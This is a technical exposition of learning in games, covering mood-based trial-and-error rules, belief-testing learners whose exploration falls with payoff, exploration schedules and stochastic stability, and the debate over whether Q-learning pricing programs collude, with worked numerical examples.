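Learners with memory have many possible equilibria, but theory can predict the outcome much more precisely if agents explore less when they earn more. Bergin and Lipman used this idea to reverse the prediction in one coordination game. More generally, if satisfied agents rarely explore, they seldom leave an outcome that satisfies everyone, so vanishing noise tends to select it. Several learning rules build on this idea but differ in which outcomes they treat as satisfying everyone.

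### Content and discontent agents

*Learning Efficient Nash Equilibria in Distributed Systems* (Pradelski and Young, 2010) gives each agent a mood, a benchmark action and a benchmark payoff that it expects from that action. In the paper's example, a content commuter takes the usual route, occasionally tries another, and may adopt it if it is faster. If the usual route gets slower for several days in a row, the commuter becomes discontent and tries routes at random until one seems good enough.

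In the formal rule, a content agent experiments with probability ε. If the experiment raises its payoff by Δ, the agent adopts the new action with probability ε^G(Δ), where G falls as the gain rises. A discontent agent draws an action at random in every period and settles on it with probability ε^F(u), where u is the payoff it just received and F falls as u rises. Two intermediate moods keep agents from reacting to brief changes in payoff. A content agent whose payoff drops because of another agent becomes watchful, and turns discontent only if the payoff is below the benchmark again in the next period. If its payoff rises instead, it becomes hopeful, and raises its benchmark only if the improvement lasts.

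These intermediate moods make equilibria harder to leave than other outcomes. At an equilibrium, an agent that experiments alone gains nothing and goes back to its old action, and the others' payoffs recover before anyone turns discontent. Leaving an equilibrium therefore takes at least two experiments. At any other outcome, some agent can gain by deviating alone, so one experiment is enough if the agent adopts the new action. Once agents are discontent, they settle most easily where payoffs are high.

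Pradelski and Young prove that, with suitable F and G, the agents spend most periods in an efficient equilibrium. The game must have at least one equilibrium without randomisation, and its payoffs must have no coincidental ties. If every equilibrium involves randomisation, the most likely outcomes balance a high total payoff against a small maximum gain from deviating.

Marden, Young and Pao (2011), in *Achieving Pareto Optimality Through Distributed Learning*, aim for the highest total payoff, whether or not it is an equilibrium. Their approach needs only the content and discontent moods. *Distributed learning in congested environments with partial information* (2021) gives a formula for the change of mood in a rule of this kind. A content agent stays content if its action and payoff are the same as before. Otherwise, it becomes content with probability

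ε^(highest possible payoff − current payoff)

and discontent if not. In the prisoner's dilemma with payoffs 4, 3, 1 and 0, two discontent agents who happen to cooperate settle there with probability ε × ε = ε^2. If they happen to defect together, the probability is ε^6, and if only one defects, it is ε^4. Each of these outcomes takes one experiment to leave, because any change of action alters the other agent's payoff and usually makes it discontent. Mutual cooperation is therefore stochastically stable, although it is not an equilibrium. This requires experiments to be rarer than settling, so their probability must fall faster than ε^2 in this example. Otherwise the agents would spend much of their time searching.

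In *Distributed Learning in the Presence of Disturbances* (2016), learners also select the highest total payoff in systems exposed to random shocks. *Improved Trial and Error Learning for Random Games* (2025) attributes the difference between the two approaches to the hopeful and watchful moods, which let agents identify equilibria. The table compares the long-run outcomes in the report's two standard games, with log-linear learning for reference.

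| Learning rule | Prisoner's dilemma | Stag hunt |
|---|---|---|
| Log-linear learning | Both defect | Both gather |
| Four moods (Pradelski and Young) | Both defect | Both hunt |
| Two moods (Marden and colleagues) | Both cooperate | Both hunt |

### Testing beliefs about the others

The mood rules make good outcomes easy to enter. Wang and Wu instead make them hard to leave, by letting an agent's earnings determine how often it explores. Their model extends the belief-testing model of Yang and Wu to games whose situation changes over time and to players who may see only noisy signals of what the others do. Learning proceeds in epochs, each with four steps:

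1. *Play.* Every player keeps its strategy fixed for the whole epoch and records what it observes.
2. *Test.* With a fixed probability, each player tests whether its belief about the others is close enough to how they actually behaved in every situation.
3. *Resample.* If the test rejects the belief, the player draws a new one at random. If the belief passes, the player still draws a new one with probability ξ^f(V). Here ξ is the noise level, V is the discounted payoff the player expects, and f is an increasing function with positive values.
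4. *Respond.* Each player adopts a smooth best reply to its belief, which means it uses Boltzmann choice at a low temperature.

In this model, a player explores by drawing a new belief after a passed test. With f(V) = V and ξ = 0.1, a player that expects a payoff of 2 explores after 1% of passed tests, and one that expects 3 explores after 0.1%.

Without exploration or testing errors, the absorbing states are the *consistent* ones, in which every player's belief is close enough to the truth. Under the right settings, each consistent state is an approximate equilibrium. Wang and Wu prove (Theorem 1) that the stochastically stable states are the consistent states that maximise the lowest value of f(V) across players. If all players have the same f, the learners therefore select the equilibrium in which the worst-off player does best.

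The proof is a simple use of the tree method. The path of least resistance out of a consistent state is for the player with the lowest f(V) to explore alone, which has resistance f(V). Wang and Wu assume that this player can always draw a belief that is itself wrong and that changes the player's behaviour enough to make everyone else's beliefs wrong too. All players then reject their beliefs when they next test them. Since they can draw any belief, they can reach any other consistent state with no further resistance.

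The cost of leaving a state is therefore the same whatever the destination. Every tree has one arrow out of each state except its root, so

stochastic potential of a state = (sum of all exit costs) − (that state's own exit cost)

The state that is hardest to leave has the lowest potential. In the earlier example with conventions A, B and C, the hardest one to leave was not selected, but there the difficulty of leaving a convention depended on which one came next.

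The tipping point also disappears under this rule. One dissatisfied player is enough to move a group of any size away from all-Hare, whereas the 20 stag hunters needed 13 simultaneous explorers. In the two-player stag hunt, with f(V) = V and one-shot payoffs as values, the resistance to leaving is 4 for hunting and 2 for gathering, so the learners select hunting. A third equilibrium, in which both players hunt two-thirds of the time, is worth about 2.67 to each. It is therefore harder to leave than gathering, although ordinary best-reply learning would leave it after the slightest disturbance.

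### How a player can move the choice

Suppose a game has two equilibria. The first is worth 3 to each player, and the second is worth 5 to player 1 and 2 to player 2. If both players use f(x) = x, the exit costs are 3 and 2, and the learners select the first equilibrium. A rule that maximised the total payoff would select the second, which is worth 7 instead of 6.

This difference matters even when the noise is not extremely small. If the players test equally often and are equally likely to settle in either equilibrium after a departure, they spend about 83% of their settled time in the first equilibrium at ξ = 0.1 and about 98% at ξ = 0.01.

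Player 1 would prefer the second equilibrium and can get it by exploring more readily:

| Exploration functions | Exit cost of (3, 3) | Exit cost of (5, 2) | Selected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both use f(x) = x | 3 | 2 | (3, 3) |
| Player 1 uses x/2, player 2 uses x | 1.5 | 2 | (5, 2) |
| Both use x/2 | 1.5 | 1 | (3, 3) |

In the second row, player 1 is now the player most likely to upset the first equilibrium. Any multiplier below two-thirds does the same. Player 2 can undo this effect by adopting the same function.

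When two equilibria are tied, a tiny change by one player can break the tie. In an example from Yang and Wu, a couple choose between the opera, which gives them 2 and 1, and football, which gives them 1 and 2. With f(u) = u for both players, the resistance to leaving each outcome is 1, and both outcomes are stochastically stable. If player 2 uses u − 0.1 instead, the resistance to leaving the opera falls to 0.9, and only football remains stable. But if player 1 then switched to u − 0.2, only the opera would be stable. The theorem takes the functions as given, so it does not determine where such a series of changes would end. It also ignores the payoff lost to extra exploration, which disappears in the limit but not at any noise level that a real player would use.

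### Longer memory and the Cournot result

In repeated games where players condition their actions on the last L public signals, increasing L never lowers the selected minimum of f(V), as long as the exploration functions and other learning settings stay the same (Theorem 2). Players with longer memory can copy any shorter-memory equilibrium by ignoring the extra signals, so the best available equilibrium cannot get worse.

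The prisoner's dilemma with a discount factor of 0.9 shows why the gain can be large or zero. Without memory, the only equilibrium is mutual defection, which is worth 10 to each player. One round of memory allows the punishing strategies described earlier, and cooperation is worth 30. More rounds of memory cannot raise the minimum, because no outcome gives both players more than 30.

Theorem 3 applies this to Cournot competition, where firms repeatedly choose quantities and see a noisy public signal of everyone's output. The theorem requires that some combination of outputs give every firm more profit than the one-shot equilibrium does. Wang and Wu measure collusion with an index based on the profit of the worst-off firm. The index is 0 at the lowest one-shot equilibrium profit and 1 at the highest average profit the firms could earn together. If recall is long enough, firms are patient enough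 and the signal is accurate enough, suitable learning settings make the index positive in every stochastically stable state. If the firms are also identical and equal outputs can maximise their joint profit, the index can come as close to 1 as desired.

A small market shows what the proof needs. Let the price be 12 minus total output, with no production costs and whole-number outputs. In the one-shot equilibrium, two firms each produce 4 and earn 16. If each produces 3, each earns 18. A firm that expands alone from 3 to 4 or 5 earns 20, a gain of 2. The proof uses a strategy that punishes any detected deviation by returning to the one-shot equilibrium for a fixed number of periods. Each period of punishment costs the deviator 2, so one period is not quite enough at any discount factor below 1. Two periods are enough if

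2δ + 2δ² > 2

which holds for any discount factor above about 0.62. Permanent punishment would require only one round of memory, but a single misread signal could then end cooperation for good.

This equilibrium gives the worst-off firm 18 per period, so any equilibrium that leaves a firm with only 16 has a lower exit cost. Producing 4 in every period is still an equilibrium of the repeated game, but it is no longer stochastically stable. So this result selects among equilibria, unlike the folk theorem of Askenazi-Golan and colleagues.

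Wang and Wu call collusion "inevitable" under these conditions. That word fits the theorem when firms are identical, but when they differ, a positive index does not show that every firm gains or that buyers pay more. For example, if two firms earn 10 and 4 in the one-shot equilibrium, an outcome that gives them 6 each has a positive index, although total profit falls from 14 to 12.

### What the learners must know, and for how long they must watch

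Wang and Wu's players need much more information than the simple Q-learners in most pricing experiments. They must know their own payoff function, how actions change the situation, and how likely each signal is after each combination of actions, but they don't need to know the others' payoffs or beliefs. Pradelski and Young's agents keep track of a mood, an action and a payoff, and don't even need to know that they are in a game.

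The signals must also distinguish between any two strategies the others might be using. With three Cournot firms, for example, a firm that saw only its own profit could not tell which rival had raised its output, since the market price depends only on total output. The Cournot theorem avoids this problem by assuming that every firm sees a signal of each firm's output.

All players must start and end each epoch together and keep their strategies fixed during it. In the repeated games, they must also be able to restart play from an empty history several times within an epoch, because otherwise they would observe the opening periods only once. Wang and Wu acknowledge these requirements as limitations of the current version. Real competitors could hardly restart their market, and agreeing on when to do so would itself look like coordination.

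Epochs must be long because testing errors have to be rarer than exploration. In Yang and Wu's version for one-shot games, a sufficient length is

T = 2m/(d − τ)² × ln(2/α)

where m is the number of action combinations available to the others, τ is the tolerance of the test, d is the distance from the truth of the wrong belief that is hardest to reject, and α is the permitted error rate. Take the two-player stag hunt with f(u) = u and ξ = 0.01. The permitted error must be smaller than ξ^8, because the players' payoffs can add up to 8, so let α be ξ^9. If d exceeds τ by 0.1, an epoch takes about 17,000 periods, and if it exceeds τ by 0.01, about 1.7 million.

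Even with the shorter epochs, learners who start by gathering take a long time to leave it. Each explores with probability 0.01² per test, so if they test in nearly every epoch, they first leave after about 5,000 epochs, or 84 million periods. They may then settle on gathering again. Leaving the hunting equilibrium takes about 10,000 times as long.

Longer memory makes the problem worse, because players must test their beliefs in every situation. With the 15 prices used in the Calvano experiments, remembering two rounds instead of one raises the number of situations from 225 to 50,625. Some hardly ever occur. If two firms each choose a certain output only 1% of the time, the chance that both chose it in each of the last two rounds is one in 100 million. Wang and Wu's bound on the epoch length accounts for such rare situations and exceeds 10^17 periods with these figures. Epochs that long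 are sufficient, and a sharper analysis could show that shorter ones are enough, but longer memory clearly makes learning harder even as it improves the selected outcome.

### A design, not a description of existing products

As in Yang and Wu's model, the process is irreducible because a newly drawn belief can be any belief. The selection result also depends heavily on this assumption. A Q-learner revises one estimate at a time, usually by a small amount, whereas these players can replace their whole view of the others in a single step. If they drew only beliefs close to their current ones, some conventions would be further apart than others. The resistance to leaving a convention could then depend on which convention the players move to, and the analyst would have to compare trees again.

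Standard exploration rules also lack the required link between exploration and earnings. Adding 100 to every payoff would leave epsilon-greedy and Boltzmann probabilities unchanged but would make Wang and Wu's learners explore far less. Theorem 3 therefore describes how a particular design would behave and is not direct evidence about pricing software already in use.

Pradelski and Young say they do not claim to describe real behaviour. They note that bees search near the last flower when it yields plenty of nectar and further away when it does not. They would not be surprised if people behaved similarly, but they knew of no study that had tested this. Their aim was distributed control, in which an engineer chooses the rule that each component follows. For example, an engineer might want the turbines of a wind farm to maximise the farm's total power without a central controller.

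When the agents are competing sellers, though, the same rule hurts buyers, because it maximises only the sellers' payoffs. Two sellers using the two-mood rule in the pricing version of the prisoner's dilemma would spend most of their time at the high price, even though the rule contains no instruction to collude.

Undercutting would not necessarily be profitable, either. A seller that switched permanently to the low price would earn 4 once, but its rival would then become discontent and draw prices at random. During this search the undercutter would earn 2.5 per period on average, less than the 3 it earned before, and it would earn only 1 if the rival settled on the low price. The same kind of random search helps turbines in a wind farm find a better configuration, but here it would reduce the earnings of a seller that competes.

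## What happens when exploration dies out during a single run

When exploration fades during a run, the exploratory moves needed to leave a convention may never happen, so the run can end in a convention that is not stochastically stable. Whether this happens depends on how fast the exploration rate falls and how many simultaneous exploratory moves each change of convention needs.

### Which transitions keep happening

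Suppose a transition requires k agents to explore in the same period, and let ε(t) be the exploration rate in period t. The chance of the transition in that period is roughly a constant times ε(t)^k. Whether it keeps happening depends on the sum

ε(1)^k + ε(2)^k + ε(3)^k + …

If the sum is finite, the k agents explore together only a finite number of times, and after the last of these the transition can no longer occur. If the sum is infinite and the agents explore independently, they keep exploring together for ever. (This is the Borel-Cantelli lemma from probability theory.)

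Under a power-law schedule, ε(t) = 1/t^a, the sum is infinite exactly when a × k is at most 1. The 20 stag hunters need 8 exploratory moves to leave all-Stag and 13 to leave all-Hare, so the outcome depends on a:

| Exponent a | Chances to leave all-Stag | Chances to leave all-Hare | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Up to 1/13 | Recur for ever | Recur for ever | Share of time at Hare approaches 100% |
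| Above 1/13, up to 1/8 | Recur for ever | Run out | Settles at all-Hare |
| Above 1/8 | Run out | Run out | Can settle at either |

Only the first two rows guarantee the stochastically stable outcome, and both require exploration to fade very slowly. With a = 1/8, the agents still explore at a rate of 18% after a million periods and 7.5% after a billion.

Simulated annealing, a method for finding the lowest point of a function, has the same requirement. It always accepts downhill steps, and it accepts an uphill step of height h with probability exp(−h/τ), where the temperature τ falls over time. Hajek (1988), in *Cooling Schedules for Optimal Annealing*, proved that under mild conditions the probability of being at a global minimum approaches 1 exactly when the sum of exp(−d/τ(t)) over all periods is infinite. Here d is the depth of the deepest local minimum that is not a global one. If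 τ(t) = c/log t, then c must be at least d. If ε = exp(−1/τ), Hajek's sum becomes the sum of ε^d, which is the test above with d in place of k. In the stag hunt, d is 8.

Engineers cool slowly to find the best solution, but stag hunters who cool slowly end up at the convention with the lower payoff. Memoryless sellers who cool slowly end up at the low price, which is worse for them and better for buyers.

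### The usual schedule in numbers

The 2020 pricing experiments used the schedule ε(t) = exp(−βt) with β = 0.000004, so the sum of ε^k over all periods is about 1/(kβ), which is finite for every k. Each program therefore makes about 250,000 random draws in an endless run, and about 125,000 of them fall in periods when the other program also draws randomly. The table shows how many draws remain at different points in a run.

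| After period | Exploration rate | Draws still to come, per program | Joint draws still to come |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | 250,000 | 125,000 |
| 1 million | 1.8% | 4,600 | 42 |
| 2 million | 0.03% | 84 | 0.01 |
| 3 million | 0.0006% | 1.5 | 0.000005 |

About 98% of the joint draws come in the first 500,000 periods. After two million periods, a convention that takes two simultaneous moves to leave is effectively permanent, and after three million, one that takes a single move to leave is nearly so.

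An exponential schedule fails the divergence test for every k, but it can still produce far more exploration than a schedule that passes. The next table compares expected draws over the first two million periods.

| Schedule | Draws per program | Joint draws | What recurs for ever |
|---|---|---|---|
| exp(−0.000004t) | 250,000 | 125,000 | Nothing |
| 1/t | 15 | 1.6 | Single draws |
| 1/√t | 2,800 | 15 | Single and joint draws |

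Memoryless sellers can leave any high-price state through single exploratory moves, but they need two simultaneous ones to leave the Nash state. Under the 1/t schedule, they are therefore certain to settle permanently at the competitive price if the run never ends. But each program makes only about 15 random draws in the first two million periods and two or three more in the next 18 million, so in a finite run the number and timing of the draws matter more than this long-run result.

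### Ratings formed while both sellers experiment

When exploration is concentrated at the start, each program tests its prices against a rival that is also testing prices. Lambin (2024), in *Less than meets the eye*, argues that this simultaneous testing, together with the slow correction of old estimates, causes the high prices in the 2020 experiments. His analysis uses a simpler exploration schedule in which, as Xu and Zhao describe it, the programs explore fully in one phase and not at all in the next.

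In the earlier prisoner's dilemma, with payoffs of 4, 3, 1 and 0, two such phases can produce a high price. Suppose two memoryless programs with a learning rate of 0.1 and a discount factor of 0.9 first choose prices at random. Against a random rival, the low price earns 2.5 on average and the high price 1.5, so their average ratings are 25 and 24. Exploration then stops, and both programs charge the low price because they rate it higher.

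But the low price now earns only 1, because the rival, which used to choose the high price half of the time, now always chooses the low one. The low price's rating falls for seven periods to 23.98, just below the high price's rating of 24, so both programs switch to the high price in the same period. Each now earns 3, the rating of the high price rises towards 30, and neither program ever tries the low price again, even though both had correctly learned earlier that it was better.

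The example relies on the programs having identical ratings. A program that switched to the high price alone would earn nothing, and its rating of that price would drop. In real runs the programs differ randomly, so high prices are possible but not certain. *Learning to Charge More* derives a lower bound on the probability of high prices for Q-learning with bounded experimentation, with any number of firms and any finite list of prices.

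This problem can also arise without Q-learning. Baek, Farias and Wu (2026), in *Misspecified Estimate-then-Optimize Leads to Supra-Competitive Prices*, study firms that start with independent random prices. Each firm then repeatedly fits a demand model to its own prices and sales, leaving out its rivals' prices, and charges the price that maximizes its profit under that model. The paper gives conditions under which prices settle above the Nash equilibrium.

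In *Collusion by mistake*, Abada, Lambin and Tchakarov (2024) study a simplified model of memoryless Q-learners in a prisoner's dilemma. Constant exploration over an infinite horizon rules out cooperation in this model. But if both programs at some point assign cooperation a higher value than competition, and exploration then fades too quickly, they never learn to compete. The paper also simulates a Cournot market in which programs remember one period, with final exploration rates of 0.1%, 1% and 10%. Higher rates led to less cooperation.

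The Cournot result is weaker evidence of a mistake than the result for memoryless programs. The Cournot programs could punish deviations, and frequent exploration can also break up collusion that rests on punishment. A fall in cooperation at an exploration rate of 10% is therefore consistent with either a mistake or collusion sustained by punishment.

### Genuine or spurious?

Asker, Fershtman and Pakes found high prices in a market where punishment is impossible. In their set-up, as described by Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues (2021) in *Algorithmic collusion, genuine and spurious*, two sellers of identical goods have a unit cost of 2, buyers pay any price below 10, and the pricing programs choose from 100 prices without seeing past ones. Programs that updated their value estimate only for the price they charged settled on prices well above cost, while those that used knowledge of the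 market to update the estimates for every price at once quickly reached the competitive price.

The programs in the first group always charged the price they rated highest, with no random exploration. Every rating started very high, a method known as optimistic initialisation. When a program tries a price and earns less than its rating, it lowers that rating and moves on to another price once that one is rated higher. This continues until the highest rating matches what that price actually earns. The program may never retry a price that did badly because the rival happened to be undercutting at the time, even if the rival has since changed its price.

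Calvano and colleagues argued in their 2023 reply that this form of exploration was to blame. They compared it with random exploration from a neutral start, in which each price is initially rated at what it would earn against a rival choosing at random. Their market also has identical goods, but with a unit cost of 1, a monopoly price of 2 and 15 possible prices. They averaged results over 1,000 runs for each setting.

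| Programs | Optimistic initialisation | Random exploration |
|---|---|---|
| No memory | Well above cost | About 1.07, the lowest price above cost |
| One period of memory, discount factor near 0 | High | Competitive |
| One period of memory, high discount factor | High | High, with over 80% of monopoly profit |

Punishment can sustain high prices only if the programs have both memory and patience, so Calvano and colleagues removed one or the other, setting the discount factor near 0 to remove patience, to see whether prices fell. Under random exploration, high prices disappeared in both cases. They also forced a program to undercut its rival. The rival punished the cut in patient pairs that explored randomly, but not in optimistically initialised pairs that lacked memory or patience.

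Both sides agree that random exploration helps. Asker, Fershtman and Pakes found that adding it to optimistic initialisation lowered prices, and that more exploration lowered them further. Calvano and colleagues also attribute the high prices in Waltman and Kaymak's Cournot simulations to poor exploration, as the temperature fell too quickly for the programs to learn properly.

Lambin removed the programs' memory in a replication of the 2020 market, and prices were still above the competitive level. He concludes that the apparent punishments do not cause the high prices, and that both arise because the programs experiment at the same time and learn slowly.

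Differences between the two markets may explain the conflicting results. With identical goods, a seller at 1.50 that undercuts an equal rival by 0.10 wins every customer, and its profit rises from 0.25 to 0.40, a 60% increase. In the 2020 market, the products are imperfect substitutes, and the forced price cuts in Lopes de Moraes and De Losso's replication added only 0.035 to a profit of about 0.32, or 11%. A program can miss the smaller gain more easily. The competitive result for identical goods therefore doesn't establish that memoryless programs would also compete in the 2020 market, which is the one in dispute.

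The amount of exploration also differed. The 2023 paper gives a single value of β for random exploration, 0.0004, which is a hundred times the value in the 2020 experiments and leaves each program about 2,500 random draws. A memoryless program has 15 ratings to learn, so it gets about 167 draws per rating. A program with one period of memory has 3,375 ratings, so it would get less than one draw per rating, compared with about 74 in the 2020 experiments. If the runs with memory used the same β, those programs explored much less thoroughly than the memoryless ones, which makes the comparison between them less informative.

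Both punishment and slow learning would produce prices that rise with the discount factor, so the discount-factor test is not decisive either. Xu and Zhao note that high prices disappear in many simulations when the discount factor is low, but their own memoryless programs also take far longer to abandon high prices as the discount factor rises.

Lambin's replication also leaves a gap, because programs with memory may reach high prices in a different way from programs without it. Meylahn and Schäfer provide evidence of such a way in a prisoner's dilemma, where learners with one period of memory can spend most of the time playing cooperative strategies even though they explore at a constant rate. Fading exploration cannot explain this cooperation, although the result comes from a two-action game rather than the pricing market.

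### When only the entrant explores

If prices are high because the programs experiment at the same time, programs that learn at different times should compete more. This happened in Lambin's sequential-entry simulations, where prices became competitive when only the entrant explored.

Conjeaud (2026), in *Algorithmic collusion with endogenous exploration*, proves that if one of two memoryless Q-learners never explores and the other explores at a constant rate, both eventually learn the competitive action. The result covers the prisoner's dilemma, first-price auctions and price competition between sellers of imperfect substitutes.

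The proof depends on the non-exploring program ceasing to cooperate after enough defections. Unlike a program whose training has ended, it keeps updating its ratings. Suppose it rates the high price at 30 and the low price at 12, as in the earlier example. In each period when it charges the high price and the entrant undercuts it, the high price's rating falls by 1%. The low price always earns at least 1 per period, so its rating never falls below 10. After 110 periods of undercutting, the high price's rating is below 10, and the program charges the low price from then on because it never explores.

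The rating rises again when both sellers set a high price, so scattered undercuts may not have this effect. But an entrant that keeps exploring will eventually produce a long enough run of low prices. Once the incumbent charges the low price permanently, the entrant faces a constant rival and learns to charge the low price too.

Abada and Lambin, in *Artificial Intelligence*, also trace seeming collusion to imperfect exploration. They suggest a regulator could discipline a market by enforcing decentralised learning or by intervening while the programs learn.

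### Firms that choose their own exploration rate

Exploration costs a seller money, so sellers may prefer to leave it to their rivals. Conjeaud models this as a game in which two firms each choose a constant exploration rate, let their memoryless programs play forever, and collect the long-run average payoff.

A firm that never explores has an advantage over one that does. Suppose the rival explores 10% of the time in the prisoner's dilemma above. Both programs learn the low price, but the rival still charges the high price in 5% of periods. The firm that never explores then earns 0.95 × 1 + 0.05 × 4 = 1.15 per period, and its rival earns 0.95. Two firms that always charged the low price would earn 1 each.

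A firm can also earn more by no longer exploring when both firms explore heavily. If both explore half the time and consider the low price best, each earns 1.5 on average. If one firm stops exploring, its average rises to 1.75 and its rival's falls to 0.75.

If neither firm explores, the initial ratings decide the outcome. Conjeaud draws these ratings at random from a range that includes some that lead both programs to keep charging the high price. Neither program can average less than the competitive payoff in the long run, so the expected payoff is above it. A firm that began exploring while its rival did not would get less than the competitive payoff, so it is an equilibrium for both firms never to explore.

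Conjeaud's main theorem is that every equilibrium in which firms do not randomise over rates is collusive, meaning both firms earn more than in the one-shot Nash equilibrium. A firm that earned no more than that against an exploring rival could do better by committing never to explore.

This is a weak definition of collusion. In the example, two programs that always choose prices at random each earn 2, twice the competitive payoff, without learning anything. The theorem also doesn't establish how far above the competitive level profits are in equilibrium. The equilibrium without exploration requires exploration rates of exactly zero, since even tiny positive rates lead memoryless programs to the low price in the long run.

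Conjeaud's simulations suggest that firms may prefer to explore more than is good for them jointly. He tested 40 exploration rates for each firm in a market similar to that of the 2020 experiments, and ran each pair of rates 50 times for two million periods per run. Collusion was strongest at moderate rates. He found one equilibrium in which neither firm explores and another in which both explore more than the rate that maximises their joint profit. Best replies mostly pointed towards the second.

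Runs of a prisoner's dilemma show why firms explore so much. At moderate exploration rates, the programs alternate between phases of cooperation and defection. The program that explores more learns sooner that defection is more profitable, and exploits the other until the other learns this too. But too much exploration prevents the cooperative phases, which limits how much a firm will choose to explore. With more than two firms, each has less effect on overall cooperation and less reason to limit its exploration, so equilibrium payoffs fall.

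A firm that gains from its rival's cooperation in this way would lose by committing to stop exploring, because cooperative phases don't occur if only one program explores. A firm profits from stopping when there is little cooperation to lose.

Conjeaud concludes that regulators should target the learning technology itself, because letting firms choose their exploration rates does not remove collusion. But firms can also choose a different algorithm. In Abada and colleagues' Cournot market, actor-critic programs consistently earned more than Q-learners, and seeming collusion disappeared when both firms used them. A firm in that market would have reason to abandon Q-learning, and competition could follow. But Frick's actor-critic programs learned to collude, so more advanced algorithms do not always lead to competition.

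## Cheapest transitions compared with typical play

Stochastic stability identifies the convention that learners favour when they explore extremely rarely and have unlimited time. To predict actual play, an analyst also needs to know how long the learners take to reach that convention and how they divide their time among conventions at their actual exploration rate. Even in a simple game, these considerations can lead to different predictions.

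### How long the stag hunters wait

In the 20-agent stag hunt, leaving all-Stag takes 8 simultaneous exploratory moves and leaving all-Hare takes 13, so all-Hare is stochastically stable. The table gives the average number of periods before the population leaves each convention at a constant exploration rate.

| Exploration rate | Wait to leave all-Stag | Wait to leave all-Hare |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 2,400 | 255 million |
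| 10% | 350,000 | 1.5 trillion |
| 5% | 68 million | 10^16 |
| 1% | 21 trillion | 10^25 |

If the agents chose once a second, a population in which everyone plays Stag would keep doing so for about four days at an exploration rate of 10%, and for about 680,000 years at 1%.

Suppose a population starts at all-Stag and runs for a million periods. At an exploration rate of 10%, it leaves all-Stag in 94% of runs. At 5%, it leaves in only 1.5% of runs, although in the long run it spends even less of its time at Stag than at 10%. Lowering the exploration rate therefore makes the long-run prediction sharper but less reliable for any run of fixed length.

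A Markov chain's mixing time is the time it needs to get close to its stationary distribution. *Mixing times in evolutionary game dynamics* (2012) shows that in coordination games, the mixing time grows as selection gets stronger, that is, as payoffs have more influence on which actions spread. Without mutations, stronger selection shortens the time until one action takes over. Strong selection therefore brings a population to a convention quickly and then makes that convention hard to leave.

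### When the number of routes outweighs their cost

The cost of a transition is the number of exploratory moves it needs, regardless of how many different sets of moves would cause the transition. At a realistic exploration rate, the number of such sets can matter more than the cost.

In an invented example, 20 agents can settle into one of two conventions, and each agent strays with probability ε/2 in each period. Convention A collapses if one particular agent, such as a coordinator, strays, and convention B collapses if any two agents stray in the same period. Leaving A takes one exploratory move and leaving B takes two, so B is stochastically stable. But 190 different pairs of agents can make B collapse, compared with a single agent for A.

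| Exploration rate | Chance per period of leaving A | Chance per period of leaving B | Share of time in A |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 5% | 26% | 84% |
| 1% | 0.5% | 0.45% | 47% |
| 0.1% | 0.05% | 0.005% | 9% |

At an exploration rate of 10%, the agents spend most of their time in the convention that stochastic stability rules out. The prediction becomes accurate only at rates well below 1%. In a group of 200 agents, which has 19,900 pairs, the agents spend equal time in the two conventions at a rate of about 0.01%.

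The stag hunt doesn't have this problem because its two conventions have similar numbers of routes out. The difference of five exploratory moves therefore determines the outcome at every rate in the earlier table.

### How neighbours shorten the wait

A larger population makes the wait in the stag hunt much longer. With 100 agents, leaving all-Stag takes 38 exploratory moves, and at an exploration rate of 10% the average wait rises from 350,000 periods to about 10^23. Ellison (1993), in *Learning, Local Interaction, and Coordination*, concluded that when everyone in a large population is equally likely to meet everyone else, history largely determines how people play. But if they interact with only a few neighbours, rare experiments can decide the outcome within a reasonable time.

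Placing the 20 stag hunters on a ring, where each responds only to the two agents beside it, shows why. The payoff from Stag is 4 times the share of these neighbours who play it. If one neighbour plays Hare, that payoff is 2, which is less than the 2.5 from Hare. Two adjacent agents who both stray to Hare therefore keep playing it, and the agents on either side switch to it in the next period. Hare then spreads by two agents per period and reaches all 20 nine periods after the pair strayed.

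At an exploration rate of 1%, some adjacent pair strays together about once every 2,000 periods, so the wait to leave all-Stag is at most about that long, compared with 21 trillion periods when everyone responds to the whole population. The wait is in fact shorter, because agents who stray alone at different times can also start the spread. A larger ring has more adjacent pairs, so the first pair to stray together appears sooner. Stag can't spread in the same way. An agent prefers it only when both neighbours play it, so a group of Stag players surrounded by Hare players shrinks from its ends.

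*Convergence to Equilibrium in Local Interaction Games and Ising Models* (2008) finds that neither the number of partners per agent nor the total number of links determines how fast play converges, so giving each agent fewer partners does not guarantee fast convergence.

How agents meet can also change how many mutations a transition requires. In *Equilibrium selection in evolutionary games with random matching of players*, agents play in random pairs. One convention can take over the whole population after just two agents try it and happen to meet, whereas leaving it requires a fixed fraction of the population to mutate. If everyone revises at once, this convention prevails as mutations become rare, whatever the population size. It also prevails as the population grows, at any fixed mutation rate below 1.

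### How long memoryless sellers take to compete

Memoryless pricing programs take an expected time of at most order 1/ε to reach the Nash state, where both programs charge the lowest price. The order of this bound is the same whatever the discount factor or learning rate, although both strongly affect how long high prices last in simulations.

Xu and Zhao therefore estimated the wait by simulating two sellers of identical goods, who choose from 100 prices and explore at a constant rate ε of 10^(−10). They counted a run as finished once both programs valued every price above the lowest at less than the lowest price's value at the Nash state. They measured time in units of 1/ε periods, roughly the interval between exploratory moves. On this scale, a rate of 10^(−5) gave nearly the same results. They ran each setting 100 times.

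To explain the results, Xu and Zhao treat the programs' progress as a random walk along a line of L steps that ends at the Nash state. Each exploratory move takes the programs one step closer with probability p, one step further away with probability q, or leaves them where they are. If p and q differ, the expected number of moves from the far end of the line is

L/(p − q) + q/(p − q)² × [(q/p)^L − 1]

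If p and q are equal, it is L(L + 1)/(2p). The table uses invented probabilities to show how much the sign of the drift, p − q, matters.

| Chance of a step closer | Chance of a step away | Moves needed, L = 20 | Moves needed, L = 40 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 20% | 180 | 380 |
| 25% | 25% | 840 | 3,280 |
| 20% | 30% | 99,500 | 332 million |

With a positive drift, doubling the length roughly doubles the wait. With a negative drift, the wait grows exponentially with the length.

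The drift can become negative because trials of unprofitable prices restore the inflated ratings that undercutting wears down. Xu and Zhao show this by splitting the Q-learning update into two parts:

change in rating = α(1 − δ) × (value of always earning this payoff − old rating) + αδ × (highest rating − old rating)

The second part is zero when a program charges the price it already rates highest, so it matters only when the program explores. Suppose α = 0.1, δ = 0.9 and the best price is rated 30. The program tries a price rated 15 and earns 1. Earning 1 in every period would be worth 10, which is less than 15, so the first part lowers the rating by 0.05. But the second part raises it by 1.35, so the rating rises to 16.3.

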